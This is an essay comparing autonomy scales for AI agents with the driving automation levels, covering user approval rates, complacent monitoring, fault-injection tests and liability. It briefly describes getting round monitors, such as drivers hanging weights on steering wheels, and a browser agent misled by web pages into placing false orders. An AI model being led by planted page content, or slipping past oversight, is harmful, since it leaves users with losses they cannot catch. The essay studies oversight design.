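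Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, according to the company's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let all the agent's actions be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be replacing step-by-step approval with looser supervision, which works only if they see enough to know when to interrupt.

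None of these figures shows how often users approve an action without reading it. An approval rate can hardly distinguish users who read requests from users who don't. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who reads every request and rejects only the harmful ones approves 99.9% of requests, while a user who approves everything unread approves 100%.

A developer could test whether users pay attention to an agent's requests by occasionally inserting a fake one that any attentive user would reject, and having the harness block it whatever the user answers. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. The fake requests would have to be rare and varied, or users would learn to recognize them.

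Carmakers already check whether drivers are watching. Wendling told SAE International that every Level 2 system on the road in 2021 had some form of driver monitoring. The most common kind senses the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and some Tesla owners defeated it by hanging a weight on the wheel. Super Cruise tracks the driver's face with a camera and switches itself off if the driver isn't paying enough attention. A harness could pause an agent when nobody has opened its recent changes, though this wouldn't detect users who scroll through the changes without reading them.

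### *Unsafe At Any Level* and the replies

In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) argue that the driving levels themselves encourage designs in which people fail to keep monitoring. Both come from research on how people work with automation in aviation and the military. They open with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 after his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla responded that the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that such crashes are foreseeable because engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't sustain monitoring for long. In their view, a designer who ignores that knowledge may share the legal liability.

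They mainly criticize Level 2. They call its division of work "leftover allocation" because designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver, whether or not the remaining tasks make a sensible job. They compare it to a two-person team where only your teammate has the instructions. You may have to finish the assignment without notice, and if the team fails, it is entirely your fault.

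They argue that a driver who only monitors gradually loses track of the situation and may accept the system's judgment without looking for contrary evidence. The driver's skills also deteriorate over time. Level 2 drivers must also decide when to switch the system off, although much of what it is doing is hidden from them.

Canellas and Haga conclude that the levels focus on "who does what" when they should address how the driver and the system work together. They ask whether the US road-safety regulator, which adopted the levels, should replace them. Thomas Sheridan, who helped originate levels of automation in 1978, has said that he never meant them to prescribe design. Templeton (2018), in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, argues that the levels played a small but real part in Tesla fatalities. That is hard to establish, since Tesla might well have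 sold the same feature without giving it a level number.

Defenders of the levels have answered such criticism in general terms, without replying directly to Canellas and Haga. Wendling says that the standard is a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent, and that critics need its vocabulary even to state their objections. In *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, Fernández Llorca (2021) concedes several gaps, such as what should happen when a Level 3 user fails to respond to a request to intervene. He still considers the levels a solid basis and would rather improve them than start again.

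Fernández Llorca improves the description of the levels by basing it on the human's role. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, at Level 3 the driver is the system's backup, and at Levels 4 and 5 the human is a passenger. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) likewise argues that the standard began with technical vocabulary and expanded to recognize human roles.

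These replies defend the levels as a classification. A category can describe a dangerous arrangement without recommending it, and dropping the term "Level 2" would not make anyone better at monitoring the road. But the replies don't address the objection that a manufacturer can assign people a job they can't do and then blame them for failing. Describing the levels by human role might even make this easier. Fernández Llorca holds humans fully responsible at Levels 1 and 2, whereas SAE International says its roles are technical rather than legal.

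A better answer is to limit which jobs designers may assign. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal by Koopman that does this. Its category for supervised automation would be limited to keeping the lane and controlling speed on highways, given what ordinary drivers can do as a backup. Turning at an intersection would be too dangerous, because the driver would have too little chance of correcting a mistake.

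The same limit makes sense for agents. A developer should be able to make users responsible for monitoring an agent only if they can follow what it does and stop it in time. If an agent can delete a database in a second with one command, the developer has to require approval, keep a backup or remove the permission, because a warning to pay attention would mainly protect the developer.

### What a level leaves users to find out

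A scale meant to inform users also has to be understandable to them. SAE International lists clarifying the driver's role as the first purpose of its standard, but Wendling calls the standard an engineering document that is not really aimed at the public. The committee has published a simplified chart for the public. According to Wendling, the chart's designers found no correct way to show OEDR in a picture, although the chart's main boundary depends on it.

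Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed consumers to compare the six levels of driving automation with categories designed for consumers, in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. A related paper, *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, reports that the new categories had only mixed benefits. With both sets, people were best at telling the extremes apart, and the paper suggests using just two terms, "driving" and "riding". An article in Technology and Society attributes confusion about whether people can already buy a self-driving car to the levels rather than to public ignorance. The surveys suggest that the levels are not the only cause, since categories designed for consumers didn't clearly solve the problem.

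Even a user who fully understands the levels can't tell from them how well a system performs, because manufacturers assign levels based on what they design a system to do. SAE International says no complete set of tests could conclusively identify or verify a feature's level.

The levels are also nominal, meaning the numbers are names, not ranks. Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and fractions such as 2.5 are meaningless. Wendling likewise rejects the marketing term "Level 2-Plus". Someone who buys a Level 3 car knows from the level that they may take their eyes off the road, but not how often the system will miss something while they do.

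Other pressures have to keep manufacturers honest. Wendling says a company that sells a Level 2 feature as Level 3 risks serious liability, and that its competitors will probably expose it. These pressures may work less well for agents, because many of their failures are small and private, so courts and competitors don't hear of them.

Regulators can also add the safety requirements that the levels lack, as the new Chinese and United Nations rules do for automated driving systems.

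### Adding tests to an agent scale

A scale for agent autonomy could improve on the driving automation levels by including tests from the start. Developers could use fault injection to measure how often the agent mishandles the events it is responsible for, and publish the results.

However, the scores should stay separate from the level. If an agent moved up a level whenever its detection rate passed 99%, its users' duties could change with every update, perhaps without them noticing. An agent with a high average could also fail on the one event that matters. It would be better to state the user's role and require a minimum test result before a developer may release users from monitoring. The developer would have to repeat the tests after each important change.

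The minimum should depend on how much harm the agent could do. Let m be the probability that the agent mishandles a harmful event during a task, u the probability that a watching user prevents the damage, L the loss, and c the cost of the user's attention. Watching is worthwhile if:

m × u × L > c

Suppose the agent mishandles a harmful event in one task out of 500, a watching user prevents half of the damage, and watching takes ten minutes per task. If the loss would be 40 hours of work, watching saves an average of 2.4 minutes per task, which is less time than it takes. If the loss would be 400 hours, watching saves an average of 24 minutes per task and is worth doing.

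Now suppose that users have become complacent and prevent only 10% of the damage. With a loss of 400 hours, watching saves only 4.8 minutes per task, so it is no longer worth the ten minutes it takes. But the agent has not become safer, and the expected loss without watching is 48 minutes per task. The developer therefore needs another safeguard. Under a scale based only on who monitors, the developer would have to either make users watch, which hardly helps, or tell them they need not, which sounds like an assurance of safety.

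The developer therefore has to test people as well as the agent. Before requiring users to watch the agent, the developer could inject faults while typical users supervise it and measure how many they catch in time. The tests should include people who have used the agent for weeks, since new users are probably more alert. This would partly answer the objection by Canellas and Haga, because the developer would need evidence that people can do the job of watching before assigning it to them.

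The formula also treats the user who spends time monitoring as the person who bears the loss. If an agent's mistake would mainly harm customers, the user has too little reason to monitor it, and the company or a regulator may have to set the monitoring requirement.

### One boundary, for a stated domain

Who monitors is also a poor measure of autonomy. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" for driving systems, partly because some people use it only for full automation and others use it for any level. The agent that renames copied photographs needs no watching but can decide almost nothing, while an agent with broad access to a company's servers may be free to do a great deal and need constant watching. A scale based on who monitors would rank the first agent above the second, which would be misleading if the scale's name referred to autonomy.

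The argument does support one boundary, between agents that users must watch while they work and agents that users need not watch. The developer should tell users which kind a particular version of an agent is in a stated domain. The developer should require watching only if tests show that users can do it, and should release them from it only if tests show that the agent handles enough of the relevant events by itself. As a precedent from driving, Warg and colleagues mention the software company Zenseact, which distinguishes only between supervised and unsupervised functions.

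Users who don't have to watch the agent may still have other duties, so the developer should list those too. For the coding agent, the notice might read: "When repairing programs in a private copy, this agent does not need watching. Answer its requests for permission, and review its changes before you merge them. Do not connect it to a live database."

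## Autonomy scales based on user roles, permissions or separate dimensions

The notice for the coding agent covers watching, answering requests and reviewing changes. Most proposed autonomy scales for agents are based on the user's role, the agent's permissions or separate scores for several properties, rather than on watching.

Mirsky's six-level scale from 2025 is closer to the driving levels. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks. An L3 agent can also recognize when a situation exceeds its competence, and it then hands control to a person. An agent that only gets stuck and waits does not qualify for L3. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its test agents at L2 because they sent emails and ran commands without help but couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners.

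### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". It illustrates its five levels with the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and its computer are also the same at every level.

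| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks, takes over at any time |
| L3, consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
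| L4, approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision on an important step | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| L5, observer | Delivers a finished report without asking anything | Reads the activity log, shuts the agent down |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and environment. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, while a weak one can have a lot if it runs alone on simple tasks. A change to Claude Code supports this view because it altered the user's role without requiring a new model. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. Since August, new sessions on several plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the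 default in Claude Code* (2026).

The environment still affects which level is sensible. Feng and colleagues say L5 may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, users at L2 can see the agent's work and take over if, for example, it invents references. At L4 they only have to be receptive to the agent's requests, and they depend on it to recognize which steps are important enough to need approval, which the paper lists as an open problem. At L5 users can only watch or press the off-switch. This almost reverses the order in driving, where people have to watch at the lower levels and may sleep at the higher ones. The L5 role of "observer" also describes something users may do, and it doesn't specify whether anyone has to read the log.

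Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A new tool would invalidate the certificate. To determine the level, testers would first run the agent without help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as L5. Otherwise they would add approvals, then consultation and so on until it reached that rate.

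This test makes an agent's level depend on its capability again. Suppose the required success rate is 80%, and an agent that can't receive input solves 40% of the tasks. The agent is L5 by design but fails the L5 test, and the testers can't try a lower level because it can't accept help. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much its developer lets it ask for.

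### What an agent may do without asking

Companies that deploy agents often care more about authority than about the user's experience. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil with two scales. Capability levels C1 to C5 describe what an agent can do, and allowed autonomy levels A1 to A5 describe what the company permits. Capability sets only an upper limit on permission, much as an employee who can do a job alone may still need approval.

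The permission levels have informal names based on what people have to do:

- **A1, "hands on":** people call the agent for individual tasks.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent acts under supervision.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set goals and limits, but don't supervise the steps.
- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions.

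Watching is therefore the main human task at only one of the five levels. One of the company's systems, which finds and fills gaps in drilling data, is capable enough for A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil field equipment. It could operate at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment once the equipment is installed in a well. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. The deployments show that a company can apply the framework, but without figures on errors or incidents, they don't show that it prevents harm.

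The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has considered a scale explicitly modeled on the driving levels. Its chief executive, Reavis (2026), proposes the scale for discussion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. He keeps the numbers 0 to 5 but grades agents by who approves what.

| Level | What people do under Reavis's scale | What people do in driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perform every action, with information from the AI | Drive |
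| 1 | Approve each action | Drive, with help on steering or speed |
| 2 | Approve a plan, which the agent then carries out | Watch the road and the system |
| 3 | Set boundaries and decide what falls outside them | Take over after a request or an evident failure |
| 4 | Watch for anomalies and step in | Nothing, within the operational design domain |
| 5 | Give strategic oversight only | Nothing |

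At Level 4 of Reavis's scale for agents, monitoring becomes people's main task, possibly around the clock, whereas the passenger of a Level 4 taxi may sleep. Someone who knows the driving levels could therefore wrongly conclude that a Level 4 agent needs no attention. Reavis considers Level 5, where an agent sets its own goals, unsuitable for companies today.

The best part of the proposal is its requirement that restrictions be enforced. If a policy restricts an agent to test systems but the agent has working access to live ones, the policy alone does not stop it from using them. Reavis also suggests that an agent could drop from Level 3 to Level 1 when something unusual happens. That would help only if someone were available to approve its actions.

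Other proposals stay closer to SAE International's idea of a fallback. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) interprets the driving levels as a scale of which decisions a machine makes, within what limits, and who is responsible for failure. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) treats restoring a stable earlier state as the counterpart of reaching a minimal risk condition. At the model's Level 2, a system detects problems and recommends actions, and a human decides. At Level 3, the system carries out less critical actions without continuous supervision and escalates anything outside its domain.

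### Separate scores

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality, because a single number can't show that an agent works alone but has little power. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and the Go program AlphaGo both score A.3 on autonomy, but AlphaGo scores only E.1 on efficacy because it can only affect a game, while Claude scores E.3. A Waymo taxi scores higher than Claude on autonomy (A.4) and efficacy (E.4) but lower on generality because it can only drive.

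Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's efficacy with a matrix that combines the size of its effects with the kind of environment it acts in. The environment can be simulated, "mediated" (where people have to act on what the AI produces) or physical. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in all three environments. An online purchase is hard to place in this matrix because the agent acts directly on the outside world, but not on physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as a rough guide that needs refinement.

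Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not treat monitoring as a separate dimension. They adapted their autonomy scale from the driving levels, so at A.2 a person must stay engaged and ready to take control. At A.4, the agent can perform all tasks alone in certain circumstances. A driver could stop watching at the corresponding level, but they say A.4 agents may need continuous monitoring because they make so many decisions without guidance. Reavis's scale differs from the driving levels in the same way.

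*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses only two scales. Its autonomy levels, adapted from those by Feng and colleagues, describe how the human and the agent share control and review. Its agency levels describe what the agent can reach and change. Reversibility belongs to agency because it doesn't depend on who approved the action. For example, a sent email can't be unsent, whoever approved it. Separating the two scales is clearer than ExxonMobil's A3 level, which combines supervision with reversibility.

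Using several scales makes it harder to compare agents across studies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, all with at least intermediate autonomy. It equates A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with L2, the collaborator level on the role-based scale. But an A.3 agent performs most tasks independently and relies on people for critical decisions, which sounds more like L3 or L4. The two scales divide work between people and agents differently, and the mismatch is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with either, since Feng helped write both the Index and the role-based levels.

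### Whether users approve each step or interrupt

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that users' role shifts from approving actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

The evidence that users shift away from approving actions is good, at least in this product, but the evidence that they intervene when necessary is weaker. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that users paid some attention, but the study does not report how many harmful actions they overlooked. The median turn (the agent's work between two user messages) also lasted only about 45 seconds, so a typical user could check the result almost at once. Even the 99.9th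 percentile was only about 45 minutes in January 2026, although it had nearly doubled since October.

The agent starts much of this oversight itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It asked the user to choose between approaches in 35% of the cases where it stopped, and asked for approval in 11%. In these exchanges, users acted more as consultants than as supervisors.

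Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models oversee complex tasks less closely than simple ones. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits because the model that classified the calls sometimes incorrectly labeled them as having human involvement.

People seem to take plans more seriously than individual actions. According to Anthropic's report on auto mode, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. This fits the division of work in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, and each user message led to around ten actions. Plan approval therefore matches ordinary use best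 among the permission levels that Reavis proposes. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

Anthropic measured how often human approval and an automated check each blocked dangerous commands. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of these requests (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring both approvals would have blocked only six more, for a total of 943 (89.6%). The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but neither is likely to fully explain such a large gap.

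Anthropic advises policymakers not to require approval of every action and suggests asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Its data support the first half of that advice better than the second. Requiring such approval clearly does little, but finding out whether monitoring does more would take a similar experiment in which testers watch the agent and can interrupt it.

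### Three agents on three scales

The differences between the scales are easiest to see with specific agents.

**The overnight coder** works on an isolated copy of a program while its user sleeps. It can't ask questions, so it tries another approach when it gets stuck. The user reviews the changes in the morning before merging them. The self-driving company Nuro already has research agents that work overnight and return finished changes for review.

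**The shopper** is a browser agent that orders office supplies with a company credit card. It requests approval only for orders over $100.

**The server watcher** reads logs and measurements from a company's servers and alerts an engineer when something looks wrong. It can't change anything on the servers.

The table classifies them by the boundary from the previous section, by the user's role and by Reavis's permission levels.

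| Agent | Does anyone have to watch while it works? | User's role | Permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight coder | No | L5, observer | 3 |
| Shopper | Yes, at present | L4, approver | 3 |
| Server watcher | No, but an engineer must respond to alerts | L5, observer | 0 |

The overnight coder needs no watching because it can't damage anything outside its copy. It is an L5 agent only because it can't ask questions. If its developer let it leave a question and wait until morning for an answer, it would be an L4 agent with the same abilities and almost the same risks. Reavis's Level 3 fits it best because it decides freely within an enforced boundary, though nobody is awake to handle exceptions. On the ExxonMobil scale, it falls between two levels because its changes are reversible, as A3 requires, but nobody supervises its steps, which is typical of A4.

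Someone has to watch the shopping agent for now because web pages can mislead it, as they often misled the agents in Yin and colleagues' browser study.

The server watcher does nearly all of the monitoring, but the engineer completes the detection and response because the agent can't carry out any response. Its place on the monitoring scale is therefore ambiguous. If the scale measures who completes the detection and response, the agent would belong at the bottom, with warning systems in cars. Reavis puts it there because it only provides information, but Feng and colleagues' definition puts it at the top, like their calculator agent that runs unsupervised in the background.

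Scoring autonomy separately from risk or efficacy avoids having to choose a single rating for both. Anthropic had a model rate tool calls for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10, and a group of automated system health checks received 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme would probably also give the server watcher high autonomy, but its efficacy level is less certain. It only observes the servers, which suggests E.0, but they gave ChatGPT-3.5 an E.2 because its answers influence people, and the watcher's alerts do too.

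### Which disagreements matter

The disagreement about the shopping agent matters most to users. As approvers, they would wait for the agent to request approval, but a misled agent could place 20 false orders of $90 each, spending $1,800, without requesting it. Users wouldn't learn of this risk from Reavis's scale either, because it puts the shopping agent at the same level as the overnight coding agent, which they can safely ignore until morning.

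The developer can change whether a user needs to watch the agent by changing its permissions. Suppose that the agent places a false order in one task out of 100 and that a watching user prevents half of the loss. If the agent could lose $5,000 before anyone noticed, watching would save an average of $25 per task. If the agent's card had a total limit of $200, watching would save at most $1 per task, which hardly justifies a few minutes of attention. The agent could then work unwatched even if it were no better at recognizing false pages. Permissions and monitoring are therefore hard to grade independently, because a tight enough limit can replace a watching user.

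The disagreement over the server watcher matters most for developers. Reavis considers the risk of Level 0 systems minimal and recommends controls on output quality and information leaks. That makes sense if engineers still check the servers themselves. Once they rely on the alerts, a missed failure may last until customers complain. Anthropic's low risk score doesn't capture this danger because it rates the actions an agent takes, and a missing alert is not an action. The developer would need to inject faults to measure how many the agent misses, and add a regular signal that shows the agent is still running so that engineers don't mistake a crashed watcher for a healthy server.

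Level numbers can cause problems for regulators. A rule for agents at "Level 4 and above" would cover all three agents under Feng and colleagues' levels but none under Reavis's.

The choice of scale could also determine who pays for damage. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief modeled on British law for automated vehicles, proposes its own five levels. Liability would lie mainly with users at Levels 1 to 3 and shift toward developers at Levels 4 and 5. That line would be hard to draw for the shopper, because the brief gives user approval of financial transactions as an example of a control that either Level 3 or Level 4 agents might have.

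Interface also warns against reducing users' liability automatically as their control decreases, because they might then deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. The overnight coder's user, for example, has no control during the night but full control in the morning, and should not escape responsibility for merging a faulty repair unread just because the agent was at Level 5. A court would learn more by asking who could have prevented the particular loss, and when. For the faulty repair, that includes the user who merged it, but for the 20 false orders it is more likely to be the developer, who limited each order but not the total.
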